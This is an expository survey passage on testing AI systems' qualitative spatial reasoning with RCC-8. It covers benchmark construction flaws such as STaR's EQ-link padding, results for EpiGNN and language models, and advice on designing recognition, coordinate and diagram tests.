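A problem can also state a disjunction, such as "x touches or overlaps y", without saying which relation holds. RCC-8 has eight base relations, so there are 2⁸ = 256 sets of relations that a statement could allow, including the empty set and the set of all eight.

Deciding consistency is NP-complete once a network may contain any of these sets. A proposed solution is quick to check, but no known method finds one quickly for every network. Compose-and-intersect is fast but can miss an inconsistency, and Renz and Nebel show a small network that passes even though no regions satisfy it.

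Many disjunctions cause no such trouble. Renz and Nebel (1999) found a collection of 148 of the 256 sets, including all the single base relations, for which compose-and-intersect always gives the right answer. Renz then found two more such collections, with 158 and 160 sets, and showed that no others contain all the base relations and can't be enlarged. By contrast, adding any one of 76 sets to the base relations makes the problem NP-complete. All but four of these 76 exclude partial overlap and leave open which region is a proper part of the other. An example is {TPP, TPPi}, which means that one region is a tangential proper part of the other but doesn't specify which one.

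RCC-5 follows the same pattern but is simpler. Jonsson and Drakengren's *A Complete Classification of Tractability in RCC-5* classifies all of the more than four billion possible collections of its 32 sets. The largest easy collection has 28 sets. It is the only easy collection that includes all five base relations and can't be extended without becoming hard. The four sets it leaves out all contain PP and PPi but not PO.

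For the hard cases, a solver tries the alternatives one at a time and backtracks when it reaches a contradiction. The easy collections reduce the number of alternatives. Splitting each disjunction into members of the 148-set collection, rather than single base relations, cuts the average number of branches from 4 to 1.4375. Ten regions form 45 pairs, so the theoretical search space shrinks from 4⁴⁵, about 10²⁷ combinations, to about 12 million. The savings in Renz and Nebel's experiments were smaller, but solving was still significantly faster.

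### Setting the difficulty

Based on these results, an evaluator can make a problem harder and still have an exact answer key by using longer paths, more paths, more regions, or disjunctions. Compose-and-intersect is enough to work out the key when the problem uses only base relations, but the evaluator needs a solver that searches when it includes disjunctions from the hard group.

Renz and Nebel generated random networks by setting the number of regions, the average number of statements relating each region to others, and the average number of relations each statement allows. In a second series, they used only the 76 hard sets. Most of the hardest problems were near a phase transition, the narrow range where networks go from nearly all consistent to nearly all inconsistent as statements are added. This range is a good source of difficult consistency questions, because adding more statements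 beyond it makes contradictions easier to find.

### How STaR generates its problems

Khalid and Schockaert built the main multi-step test of RCC-8, which later became part of a benchmark called STaR. In each problem, the AI system gets a network of base relations and must find the relation between two of its regions. The answer is always a single relation. The difficulty depends on k, the number of steps in each path between the two regions, and b, the number of paths.

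Random networks rarely have exactly one answer, so Khalid and Schockaert built their problems in stages. They sampled 100,000 short paths and worked out which relations each one allows between its first and last regions. They then chose b paths that have exactly one allowed relation in common. To lengthen a path, they replaced a link with a short path that composes to exactly the same relation, and repeated this until the path had k links. They also replaced some links with small networks, and checked that each finished problem was consistent.

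The composition table shows a weakness in the lengthening step. Apart from cells that involve EQ, only 12 cells contain a single relation, and that relation is always DC, NTPP or NTPPi. An EC link can therefore be expanded into a longer path only by adding EQ links, and the same is true of PO, TPP, TPPi and EQ. A nine-step path may be a two-step path with seven added links that each connect a region to an identical one. The small networks do add reasoning, but k alone overstates how much a problem needs.

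Single-path problems are affected most. If a path is a plain chain and its answer is EC, PO, TPP, TPPi or EQ, at most one link is not EQ. That link is the answer, and if every link is EQ, the answer is EQ. Khalid and colleagues later tested language models on problems in which the eight answers were equally common. On plain chains with that mix of answers, a program that reported the only relation other than EQ, or EQ if there was no other, would get at least 62.5% right, compared with 12.5% for random guessing.

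A similar problem affects StepGame, a test of directions such as "left of" and "above". Cohn and Blackwell report that its ten-step questions often need fewer than ten steps.

### From short problems to long ones

Khalid and Schockaert designed STaR to test whether systems trained on short problems can solve longer ones. They trained neural networks on 57,600 RCC-8 problems with up to three paths. The paths had two or three steps according to the paper's data table, but two to four according to its results caption. The test problems had up to nine steps.

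Their own system, EpiGNN, is a graph neural network, in which the nodes of a diagram repeatedly exchange information along its links. Each node represents a region and holds a probability for each possible relation between that region and the starting region. To pass these probabilities along a link, the network combines them with the link's relation, using a composition rule that it learns from examples. Where several links meet, it takes the smallest probability for each relation and rescales the results to add up to one. A relation that one path rules out therefore stays ruled out, as it does when a solver intersects sets of possible relations.

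The full system does this forwards from the starting region and backwards from the target. The table shows its accuracy and what happened when Khalid and Schockaert changed one part at a time.

| Version of EpiGNN | Average over all RCC-8 tests | Nine steps, three paths |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 96% | 80% |
| Forwards only | 84% | 51% |
| Numbers no longer have to be probabilities | 38% | 21% |
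| Different composition function | 13% | 13% |

Training on short problems therefore carried over to long ones. In EpiGNN, this depended on the parts that imitate compose-and-intersect. Replacing the composition function reduced the score to the level of guessing. The full system reached 74% on much larger problems, with 15 steps and eight paths. EQ links probably made this easier, because EpiGNN is designed so that composing with the identity changes nothing.

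The nearest competitor, the edge transformer, could also apply its training to long problems. It adapts the architecture behind language models to combine pairs of links. On problems with nine steps and six paths, it scored 70% and EpiGNN scored 85%. Earlier systems that learn rules and follow one path at a time could not handle the problems, because one path often leaves several relations possible.

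### Language models on the same problems

*Benchmarking Systematic Relational Reasoning with Large Language and Reasoning Models* (Khalid, Nourollah and Schockaert, 2025) tested language models on STaR problems. The prompt included a composition table, so the models didn't have to remember or derive it. The conference version, *Large Language and Reasoning Models are Shallow Disjunctive Reasoners*, adds an analysis of the models' errors.

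Without examples or extra training, ordinary language models of up to 72 billion parameters scored close to chance on all but the simplest problems. The table gives the results for three reasoning models, with 50 problems per row. The two Qwen models were trained to reason using the output of DeepSeek-R1.

| Steps | Paths | o3-mini | Qwen 14B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 90% | 20% | 8% |
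| 5 | 2 | 68% | 24% | 12% |
| 9 | 2 | 48% | 26% | 6% |
| 8 | 3 | 56% | 14% | 12% |
| 9 | 3 | 30% | 6% | 12% |
| 8 | 4 | 44% | 16% | 10% |

OpenAI's o3-mini scored 90% on nine-step problems with one path, which is less impressive given that the simple rule would get 62.5% on plain chains. With three paths, o3-mini fell to 30%, while EpiGNN scored 80%. Each row has only 50 problems, so differences of about ten points could be chance, but the fall from 90% to 30% is too large for that.

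Having more chances to make ordinary mistakes doesn't explain the fall in accuracy. If o3-mini followed each path correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others, it would get all three right 73% of the time (0.9³). But paths in multi-path problems are harder to follow, because each intermediate result can be a set of possible relations.

Khalid and colleagues also found that the models tried to list every path from start to finish but missed many. Some problems contain well over a hundred paths because the small networks inside them multiply the routes. Compose-and-intersect avoids the list by narrowing the set of possible relations at each region where routes meet. If eight regions in a row each offer two ways to reach the next, there are 2⁸ = 256 complete paths, but a solver merges two routes only eight times. The accuracy of o3-mini fell steadily as the number of merges rose. The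 Qwen 7B model wrote less when there were more paths, which Khalid and colleagues suggest was a sign of giving up early.

The prompt may have caused some of the difficulty. As printed, its composition table gives an empty list for DC followed by DC, although all eight relations are possible. Read literally, the empty list means that two DC links can never occur in a row. A single chain with only one possible answer never contains two DC links in a row, so the error could lower scores only on more complicated problems. Evaluators should list all eight relations in any cell where all eight are possible.

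### Similar scores, different methods

Khalid and colleagues also fine-tuned ordinary language models on the 57,600 short problems. This improved their scores considerably, and the fine-tuned models scored surprisingly similarly on two, three and four paths, which the results for single relations explain. For nine steps and two paths, the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B got about 46% right and o3-mini 48%, but they succeeded on different problems.

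| Correct answer | Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| TPPi, NTPPi or EQ | 36 of 36 | 4 of 12 |
| DC, EC, PO, TPP or NTPP | 10 of 64 | 20 of 38 |

o3-mini, not the fine-tuned Qwen model, found nine of ten DC cases but only one of five NTPP cases.

Qwen solved every problem whose answer was TPPi, NTPPi or EQ, and did little better than guessing on the rest. Khalid and colleagues attribute this to a shortcut. If a path consists of EQ links and at most one other relation, the answer is that relation, or EQ if there is no other, and the remaining paths can be ignored.

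The shortcut always works for EQ. All cells that contain EQ, except EQ ∘ EQ, also contain PO, TPP and TPPi, so intersecting them can never leave EQ alone. A problem can therefore have EQ as its sole answer only if one of its paths consists entirely of EQ links. Yet o3-mini found just three of six EQ answers. It used the shortcut when it came across a suitable path, but it often didn't list that path.

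The shortcut can't fully explain Qwen's results. It works equally well for TPP and TPPi, which are the same relation read in opposite directions, but Qwen was right in all 13 cases where the answer was TPPi and in only one of the 11 where it was TPP. This is partly because Qwen gave TPPi as an answer too often, and about a quarter of those responses were wrong.

The newest model in the study is o3-mini, and Khalid and colleagues warned that their conclusions could soon be out of date. GPT-5 has since answered nearly all single compositions correctly. That removes one source of error but doesn't show whether the model can keep track of many sets at once. A new test should also state whether the model may run code, because a short program can solve every STaR problem.

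### Letting a solver do the reasoning

Another approach is to have the language model translate the text into formal relations and use a solver for the reasoning. The model then needs to translate only one sentence at a time, and the solver makes no mistakes in composing or intersecting relations. Cohn and Blackwell report that this approach greatly improves results on StepGame.

Translation is the weak point. If a model translates each sentence correctly 99% of the time, independently of the others, it has a 76% chance of getting all 27 relations right in a problem with three nine-step paths. At 95% per sentence, this falls to 25%. Cohn and Blackwell describe this effect in DecompSR, a successor to StepGame with problems of up to 100 steps. Accuracy on DecompSR falls as problems get longer, even when a solver does the reasoning, because a complete and correct translation becomes less likely.

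One wrong relation can spoil the result in different ways. The table shows the effect of changing one statement at a time in the Bavaria and Austria example, where the right answer is EC.

| Correct relation | Translated as | Solver's result for x and z |
|---|---|---|
| EC(w,z) | DC(w,z) | none (inconsistent) |
| TPP(y,z) | TPPi(y,z) | DC or EC |
| EC(w,z) | TPP(w,z) | TPP or NTPP |

The contradiction in the first row is useful because the system can respond by translating the text again. The swapped regions in the second row only make the answer less precise. In the third row, the solver excludes the right answer without warning. This mistake is easy to make because "w reaches the edge of z" could describe contact from either side of the edge. In all three cases, the solver reasons correctly about a problem that differs from the one in the text.

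STaR can't measure this risk because its problems are already in formal notation. To test the combined system, an evaluator needs problems in ordinary language and should score the translation and the final answer separately. SpartQA, another question-answering test, uses descriptions in words, but according to Cohn and Blackwell it does not test composition.

### Making a harder network test

STaR also leaves out some kinds of reasoning. Khalid and colleagues note that its answers always follow from the paths between the two regions in the question, and that all its statements give base relations. *When No Paths Lead to Rome* (Das, Peñaloza and colleagues, 2025) introduces NoRA, a benchmark without these limits that uses family and everyday relations instead of regions. Some of its answers depend on a person who is not on any path between the two people in the question, and some of its statements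 are ambiguous, such as "X is the father of Y or Z". Neural networks designed for this kind of reasoning struggled with NoRA.

An evaluator can add ambiguity to RCC-8 by including disjunctions, and can avoid STaR's padding by generating problems from actual shapes. For example, the evaluator can place discs at random, as for checking the composition table, and reveal only some of their relations. The network must be consistent because the discs satisfy it. Leaving out EQ links removes the easiest shortcut. Compose-and-intersect gives the full set of possible relations for any hidden pair, so the answer can be a set of relations, which lowers the chance of guessing correctly from 1 in 8 to 1 in 255.

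An evaluator can also use the same networks to test whether a model can tell if a set of statements is consistent. Changing one revealed relation often creates a contradiction, which a solver can confirm. Half the problems should be inconsistent, so that always giving the same answer scores 50%. The evaluator should also ask for regions that satisfy the statements, or for the statements that conflict, since a correct yes or no may be luck. No published study seems to have tested language models on the consistency of RCC networks, although checking consistency is the central problem for solvers.

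## Testing with real places, coordinates and diagrams

The questions so far all include the relations to reason from. A model can answer them even if it can't tell from a map whether two countries touch. Recognising the relation between two actual regions is a different skill from inferring a third relation from two stated ones, and in practice it is usually needed first.

Recognition questions are easier to score than compositions because each has only one right answer, so a random guess is right 1 time in 8. However, four of the eight relations (EC, TPP, TPPi and EQ) depend on boundaries meeting exactly, and the slightest shift can turn EC into DC or PO. To test these four, the evaluator must specify the regions exactly and the system must read them exactly. DC, PO, NTPP and NTPPi still hold if either region changes by a small enough amount.

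Evaluators have presented the regions as names of places, as lists of coordinates and as pictures.

### Named places

Xie and colleagues asked eight models how US states and time zones relate to each other. Missouri, for example, lies inside the Central Time Zone and away from its edge, so it is a non-tangential proper part (NTPP). Illinois also lies inside, but part of its border with Indiana is also the zone's edge, so it is a tangential proper part (TPP). The models had no map, coordinates or tools, so they had to rely on what they had learned about the geography. The test had 160 questions, 20 for each relation, and the answer key came from overlaying the actual shapes.

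The models had to answer in words instead of RCC-8 names. "Within" and "contains" stood for NTPP and NTPPi, and "covered by" and "covers" stood for TPP and TPPi. One prompt gave only the list of words, another added definitions, and a third also included instructions to work step by step.

| Model | Words only | With definitions | Definitions and steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 66.9% | 79.4% | 88.1% |
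| o3-mini | 66.3% | 75.6% | 81.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.5% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.0% | 60.6% | 62.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 47.5% | 46.9% | 51.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 46.9% | 50.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 39.4% | 35.0% | 39.4% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 27.5% | 21.9% | 25.6% |

Xie and colleagues conclude that language models have no grounded understanding of spatial relations and often rely on patterns in language instead. They also think a general-purpose architecture limits how well a model can reason about space. These conclusions are hard to reconcile with a score of 88%, and some of the lost marks have simpler explanations.

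**Ordinary word meanings.** Without definitions, the models consistently failed on "covers" and "covered by", which they often confused with "contains" and "within". But most English speakers would accept that Illinois is "within" the Central Time Zone even though it reaches the zone's edge. Mapping software uses the word the same way. Under the Open Geospatial Consortium's definition, which *Foundation Models for Geospatial Reasoning* reproduces, "within" holds whether or not the inner region touches the outer one's boundary. A model that followed this usage and made no other mistakes would miss all 40 "covers" and "covered by" questions and score 75%, compared with Gemini 2.5 Pro's 72.5%.

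The distance scores fit this explanation. With words only, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-Reasoner and o3-mini gave a total of 151 wrong answers. The published averages imply that all but one of these were a single step from the right relation, such as answering "within" for "covered by". Adding definitions raised these three models' scores by 9 to 13 points.

When given definitions, the other five models gained at most 0.6 points, and three of them lost more than four. Even o3-mini, which improved overall, fell from 75% (15 right answers) to 35% (7) on "covers". Xie and colleagues suggest that the formal definition clashed with what the model had learned about the word.

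**Gaps in map knowledge.** A model that lacks information about where Eastern Time begins can't work out whether Illinois is a tangential part of the Central Time zone, even if it applies the definition of a tangential part correctly. Xie and colleagues chose states and time zones because they are widely documented, but they did not separately test which boundaries each model could identify.

Missing knowledge is unlikely to be the main cause, though. According to the paper, the reasoning models share their basic training text with the ordinary ones, yet with the same prompt DeepSeek-Reasoner scored 88.1% and DeepSeek-Chat 25.6%. In some explanations, a model correctly stated that a state's boundary meets the time zone's but still answered "within", so the error was in how it interpreted or applied the word.

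The paper's interpretation is more convincing for the weaker models. Most models answered over 80% of the "disjoint", "within" and "overlaps" questions correctly without definitions, but their wrong answers were often far off. They mistook "within" for "disjoint" more often than for any other relation, which no ordinary use of the words can explain. DeepSeek-Chat's wrong answers were almost two steps from the correct answer on average.

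Some questions also required inference. One asked how Missouri relates to the part of Missouri within the combined Mountain and Central Time Zones. The answer is "equals", because the whole state is in the Central zone. Models often treated the zones in such questions separately instead of combining them first. The total score therefore mixes vocabulary, geography, recognition and inference.

### Everyday descriptions of places

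Ji, Gao and colleagues studied the vocabulary problem directly in *Foundation Models for Geospatial Reasoning*. They collected phrases from online descriptions of places in Wisconsin, Texas and California, worked out the true relations from map data, and asked GPT-4 ten times to translate each phrase into a formal relation. It always translated "share border with" as "touches". The map data also gave "touches" for "is an enclave of", but GPT-4 gave that answer only once and usually chose "within".

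The City of Shullsburg in Wisconsin, for example, fills a hole in the Town of Shullsburg, just as Berlin fills one in Brandenburg, so the relation is EC (externally connected). Most people would probably describe the city as within the town. GPT-4's answer matches the ordinary meaning of the phrase rather than the legal boundary used in the answer key. Naming the places did not reliably help, since GPT-4 mostly reasoned about the general meaning of the phrase instead of using what it knew about them.

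### Yes-or-no questions about British wards

*GeoBenchmark* (Abayomi-Alli, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test of named places but covers less of RCC-8. It has about 39,000 questions on 809 electoral wards in British cities and the areas around them. The questions cover direction, distance and topology, but the only topological relations are "within" and "borders". The table gives the accuracy of the two small models tested.

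| | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Within", yes or no | 73.8% | 68.5% | 50% |
| "Borders", yes or no | 42.8% | 47.1% | 50% |
| "Within", three options | 58.0% | 51.7% | 33% |
| "Borders", three options | 63.6% | 55.7% | 33% |

Both models did better on topology than on direction or distance, but response biases affected the scores. Llama answered "no" to about three quarters of the yes-or-no questions, although half the correct answers were "yes". On questions with three options, both models chose the first more than half the time.

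The benchmark's method of creating false statements is also a problem. To make a false statement about borders, the program takes a pair in which one place contains the other and changes "within" to "borders". It never generates a false statement that two wards on opposite sides of a city share a border. A model could answer many of these questions without knowing where the places are, just by telling from the names which one is the larger kind of unit.

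In the multiple-choice questions, some options marked wrong may also be correct. The paper describes a "hard" wrong option as another place with the same relation to the same object. Taken literally, if a question asks which ward borders a given ward, the hard option is another ward that borders it, so it is also a correct answer. Llama's accuracy was 40.7% with hard options and 55.6% when the wrong option was only partly similar.

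GeoBenchmark is also weak evidence about combining relations. The abstract reports accuracy below 35% on questions with three relations, but the results table gives 51.5% to 61.2%. On the multiple-choice questions, both models did better with three relations than with one. Each extra relation is another clue to the same place, so adding relations doesn't necessarily make a question harder.

### Regions written as coordinates

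Coordinates remove the need to know any geography. Geographic software often stores shapes as "well-known text", which lists the corners of a polygon in order and repeats the first one at the end. Take these three squares:

- POLYGON ((0 0, 5 0, 5 5, 0 5, 0 0))
- POLYGON ((0 0, 2 0, 2 2, 0 2, 0 0))
- POLYGON ((1 1, 3 1, 3 3, 1 3, 1 1))

The second square is a tangential proper part of the first, because the two squares share a corner and parts of two sides. The third is a non-tangential proper part of the first. A reader can check both relations by comparing coordinates.

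Ji and colleagues gave language models pairs of shapes in this format, representing points of interest, roads, land parcels and census areas in Madison, Wisconsin. For each pair, the models had to choose among "equals", "disjoint", "touches", "overlaps", "within", "contains" and "crosses". To prevent easy answers, the researchers added extra points along the edges of one shape in each "equals" pair of lines or polygons, so that the two lists of numbers did not match, and used only nearby pairs for "disjoint".

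| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 with a few solved examples | 66.6% |
| GPT-4 with instructions only | 63.2% |
| GPT-4 told to think step by step | 61.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-14B with instructions only | 53.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo with a few solved examples | 47.9% |

A conventional classifier reached 63.3%, about the same as GPT-4. It received embeddings (lists of numbers that a language model produces to summarise a text) rather than the coordinates themselves, but it had 160 training examples for each combination of shape types and relation.

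The test includes points and lines, which are not regions in RCC, so these figures are not RCC scores. Only six of the 35 combinations of shape types and relation involve two polygons, if we count "disjoint" for every pair of types. Some of the seven possible answers are also impossible for some pairs. A point can't overlap a polygon, for example. A guesser who knew which relations each pair allows would get about 26% right, compared with about 14% for one choosing at random from all seven.

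The six possible answers for two polygons are more detailed than RCC-5 but less detailed than RCC-8. They distinguish regions that touch from regions that are apart, as RCC-8 does, but "within" covers both TPP and NTPP. A test of RCC-8 would have to split "within" and "contains" by checking whether the boundaries meet.

GPT-4's errors varied with the type of shape. It usually recognised overlapping polygons, though it sometimes answered "contains" or "disjoint". It rarely recognised overlapping lines. When a point or line lay on the edge of a polygon, it often answered "within" instead of "touches". Ji and colleagues see people blur this distinction in everyday speech too.

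Working step by step did not help, even with examples that went through interiors and boundaries in order. GPT-4 often misjudged whether the two interiors meet, which was the first step, and the later steps built on that mistake. DeepSeek-R1-14B tried to "plot them mentally", but tended to treat the coordinates as a sequence rather than as a whole shape.

In a reversed version of the task, GPT-4 was given one shape and a relation and had to write a second shape that satisfied the relation. It succeeded 76% of the time. GPT-4 was better at writing a polygon that contains a given shape than one that lies within a given polygon. These relations are converses, so a system that handled both shapes equally well should perform similarly on the two tasks. Ji and colleagues think that the model built its answer by reusing the coordinates it was given, which works better for writing a containing polygon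 than a contained one.

The newest model in the study is a small version of DeepSeek-R1, so the results are weak evidence of how current models would perform. Ordinary software does this task routinely and computed the answer key, so the evaluator should again state whether the model may run code.

### Reading diagrams

People usually learn RCC-8 from pictures of two circles. Blackwell and Cohn tested whether models can recognise the relations in such diagrams, whether they can draw them, and whether diagrams help them reason. No state-of-the-art model was fully reliable at recognising the relations.

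The best models usually did better with vector diagrams than with raster diagrams. A raster image is a grid of coloured pixels, while a vector image describes its shapes in code, for example by giving a circle's centre and radius. SVG, the common vector format on the web, is plain text, so a model can calculate the relation between two shapes from the code without processing an image.

Suppose the file describes a circle of radius 60 centred at (100, 100) and another of radius 40 centred at (120, 100). The centres are 20 apart, which equals the difference between the radii, so the smaller circle touches the larger one from inside (TPP). Moving the smaller circle's centre to (110, 100) gives NTPP. A model can calculate both relations from the numbers in the file, so a high score on vector diagrams may show skill with coordinates more than skill with pictures.

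Blackwell and Cohn also found that models recognised squares and circles more easily than triangles and irregular blobs. Part of the reason may be that blobs require more calculation, since a circle is defined by three numbers and a blob by a long list of curves. Familiarity could matter too, because textbooks rarely illustrate RCC-8 with blobs. A model that recognises TPP only between circles has probably learned the usual picture rather than the relation, so a test should include irregular shapes.

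Relations that depend on exact tangency caused particular trouble. In a raster image, TPP and NTPP can differ by a gap one pixel wide. This is one of the few cases where people would also struggle, and an evaluator has to make sure the image contains enough information to determine the answer.

Research on other images suggests that models lose a lot of information when they process plain shapes. *Can Vision-Language Models See Squares?* (2026) gave models from three families pictures of 15 × 15 grids and asked them to copy out which cells were filled. Each grid was drawn both with text characters and with black and white squares. With squares, the models' F1 score, which combines precision and recall for the filled cells, was 29–39%, 34 to 54 points lower than with characters. They got 60–73% of all cells right with squares, but a reply that marked every cell empty would get 58–89% right,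 depending on the grid.

Earlier scores may be out of date because AI vision has improved quickly. *Vision language models are blind* (Rahmanzadehgervi, 2024) reported that four leading models averaged 58% on seven tasks with simple interacting shapes, and that the best reached 78%. In November 2026, Gemini 4 Neon scored 94.0% on Roboflow's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark* (2026). That benchmark doesn't test RCC-8, and a model with a good general score can still have trouble judging exact contact, which few everyday images require.

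### Drawing diagrams and reasoning with them

Blackwell and Cohn also asked image and video generators to illustrate the relations. Video suits conceptual neighbours because a clip can show one disc sliding across another. The generators did poorly on both the relations and the neighbours, except when the output was SVG code.

The exception makes sense, because a system that writes SVG can make two circles touch by setting the distance between their centres equal to the sum of their radii. A system that produces pixels can't control contact as directly. SVG is also easier to score, since a program can compute the relation from the code, whereas a person has to look at a raster image and judge whether the shapes touch.

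In *LMM Modality Transfer* (Majic, Huang and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI model described a picture of coloured squares in a grid, and a fresh copy of the model tried to redraw the picture from the description. The models struggled even though the task did not require exact tangents. Keeping the description lets an evaluator see whether the first copy misread the picture or the second drew it wrongly.

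Prompting language models to reason with diagrams helped little on composition questions, where the best models have little room to improve. A diagram, whether drawn or made of text characters, is also not enough for the task, because it can show that a relation is possible but not that one is impossible.

### Making contact unambiguous

Several common ways of drawing regions produce pictures that fit more than one relation.

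**Opaque colours** can make a diagram ambiguous. A small disc on top of a larger one could show NTPP, or it could equally show EC, with the small disc filling a hole in the larger region. If one disc hides part of another, the picture could show two overlapping discs (PO) or a disc touching a crescent (EC). Two equal regions look like one. Transparent colours solve all three problems because the shared area appears in a mixed colour. The prompt should explain what the mixed colour means.

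A thick outline can make separate shapes in an SVG diagram appear to touch, because half of the outline's width lies outside the shape's edge. If two discs are three pixels apart and each has a four-pixel outline, the outlines will overlap, although the relation calculated from the code is DC. Using filled shapes without outlines avoids this.

In a raster image for DC or NTPP, the gap between the two regions' boundaries should be wide enough to remain visible if the service shrinks the picture before it reaches the model. For EC and TPP, squares that share part of a side are clearer than circles that meet at a point. RCC-8 treats both kinds of contact alike, so an evaluator can start with shared sides and test single points separately. A model that fails only on single points has a problem with fine detail.

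Rounding is the main danger when a test uses coordinates, because it can open a gap between two regions that touched. Whole-number coordinates represent contact exactly. If the test uses real places, the evaluator should round the coordinates first, then calculate the answer key from the rounded values.

Real places need the most checking. If the shapes of states and time zones come from different files, their boundaries may differ by a few metres where they should coincide, and software will report PO instead of TPP. A relation can be checked by slightly expanding and shrinking one of the regions and recalculating. DC, PO, NTPP and NTPPi should stay the same, and if the relation changes, the data isn't precise enough to settle the answer. For the other four relations (EC, EQ, TPP and TPPi), both shapes should use the same boundary points.

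Long land borders make good examples of EC. Lakes and coasts are less suitable, because official boundaries often extend into the water. In Ji and colleagues' map data, for instance, Racine overlaps Lake Michigan, although the description places the city "on the shore". Corners such as the one where Arizona meets Colorado are valid examples, but the prompt needs to define the relation, since many people would say the two states do not border each other.

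A test also needs enough questions to measure accuracy precisely. With 20 per relation, as in the test of states and time zones, 15 right answers are compatible with a true accuracy of about 53% to 89%. A program can easily draw hundreds of diagrams with different sizes, positions and colours.

### Separating errors of perception from errors of inference

When a model answers a question about a picture wrongly, it may have misread the picture or reasoned badly from what it saw. Findings from other visual tasks differ on which is more common. In *Challenging VLMs’ Structural Spatial Intelligence through Complex Reasoning Tasks* (2025), models had to solve geometry problems from video. Their performance more than doubled when the key measurements were given in text, so they had evidently failed to extract them from the video. *Understanding Space Is Rocket Science* (2025), which uses 482 pairs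 of everyday images and captions, finds that models can locate the objects but reason poorly about how they are arranged.

The balance thus depends on the material, so an RCC test should measure both. *VRIQ* (2026) does this for visual puzzles by adding separate questions about perception and reasoning. The same approach works for a composition, using one picture of x and y and another of y and z:

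1. Show each picture and ask which relation it shows.
2. State the two relations in words and ask which relations are possible between x and z.
3. Show both pictures, without naming the relations, and ask the same question.

The pictures have to be separate, because if all three regions appeared in one picture, the model could read off the relation between x and z without inferring it. The prompt should also state that the pictures are only examples of the relations and that exact sizes and positions don't carry over from one picture to the other.

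Suppose a model recognises the relation in 90% of the pictures and gets 99% of the stated compositions right. If the errors are independent, it should get about 80% of the third kind of question right (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.99). A score of 60% would mean it has trouble reasoning from the relations it identifies in pictures, even though it can do each part alone. The estimate is slightly low, because a misread relation sometimes still leads to the correct answer.

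An evaluator can also ask the model to name both relations before it answers, then check whether the answer follows from the relations it named. If the pictures show EC and TPP, the right answer is {EC, PO, TPP, NTPP}. A model that misreads EC as DC and answers {DC, EC, PO, TPP, NTPP} has made only a perceptual mistake, because its answer is correct for DC ∘ TPP.

Recognisable content can hide both kinds of error. Hou and colleagues (2025) found in *Do Vision-Language Models Really Understand Visual Language?* that six models could identify the things in a diagram but were much worse at identifying the relations between them, and that much of their apparent success came from background knowledge. A model shown a labelled map of Germany may answer from memory that Hesse lies inside it. Removing the labels, or drawing an invented country, forces the model to use the picture.

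For named places, the evaluator can similarly supply the geography in words. The prompt could state that all of Illinois keeps Central Time and that part of its border is also the border of the time zone. If the model then answers correctly, it was missing the map knowledge. If it still answers "within", the evaluator can replace the everyday words with invented names and definitions to test whether the wording caused the error.
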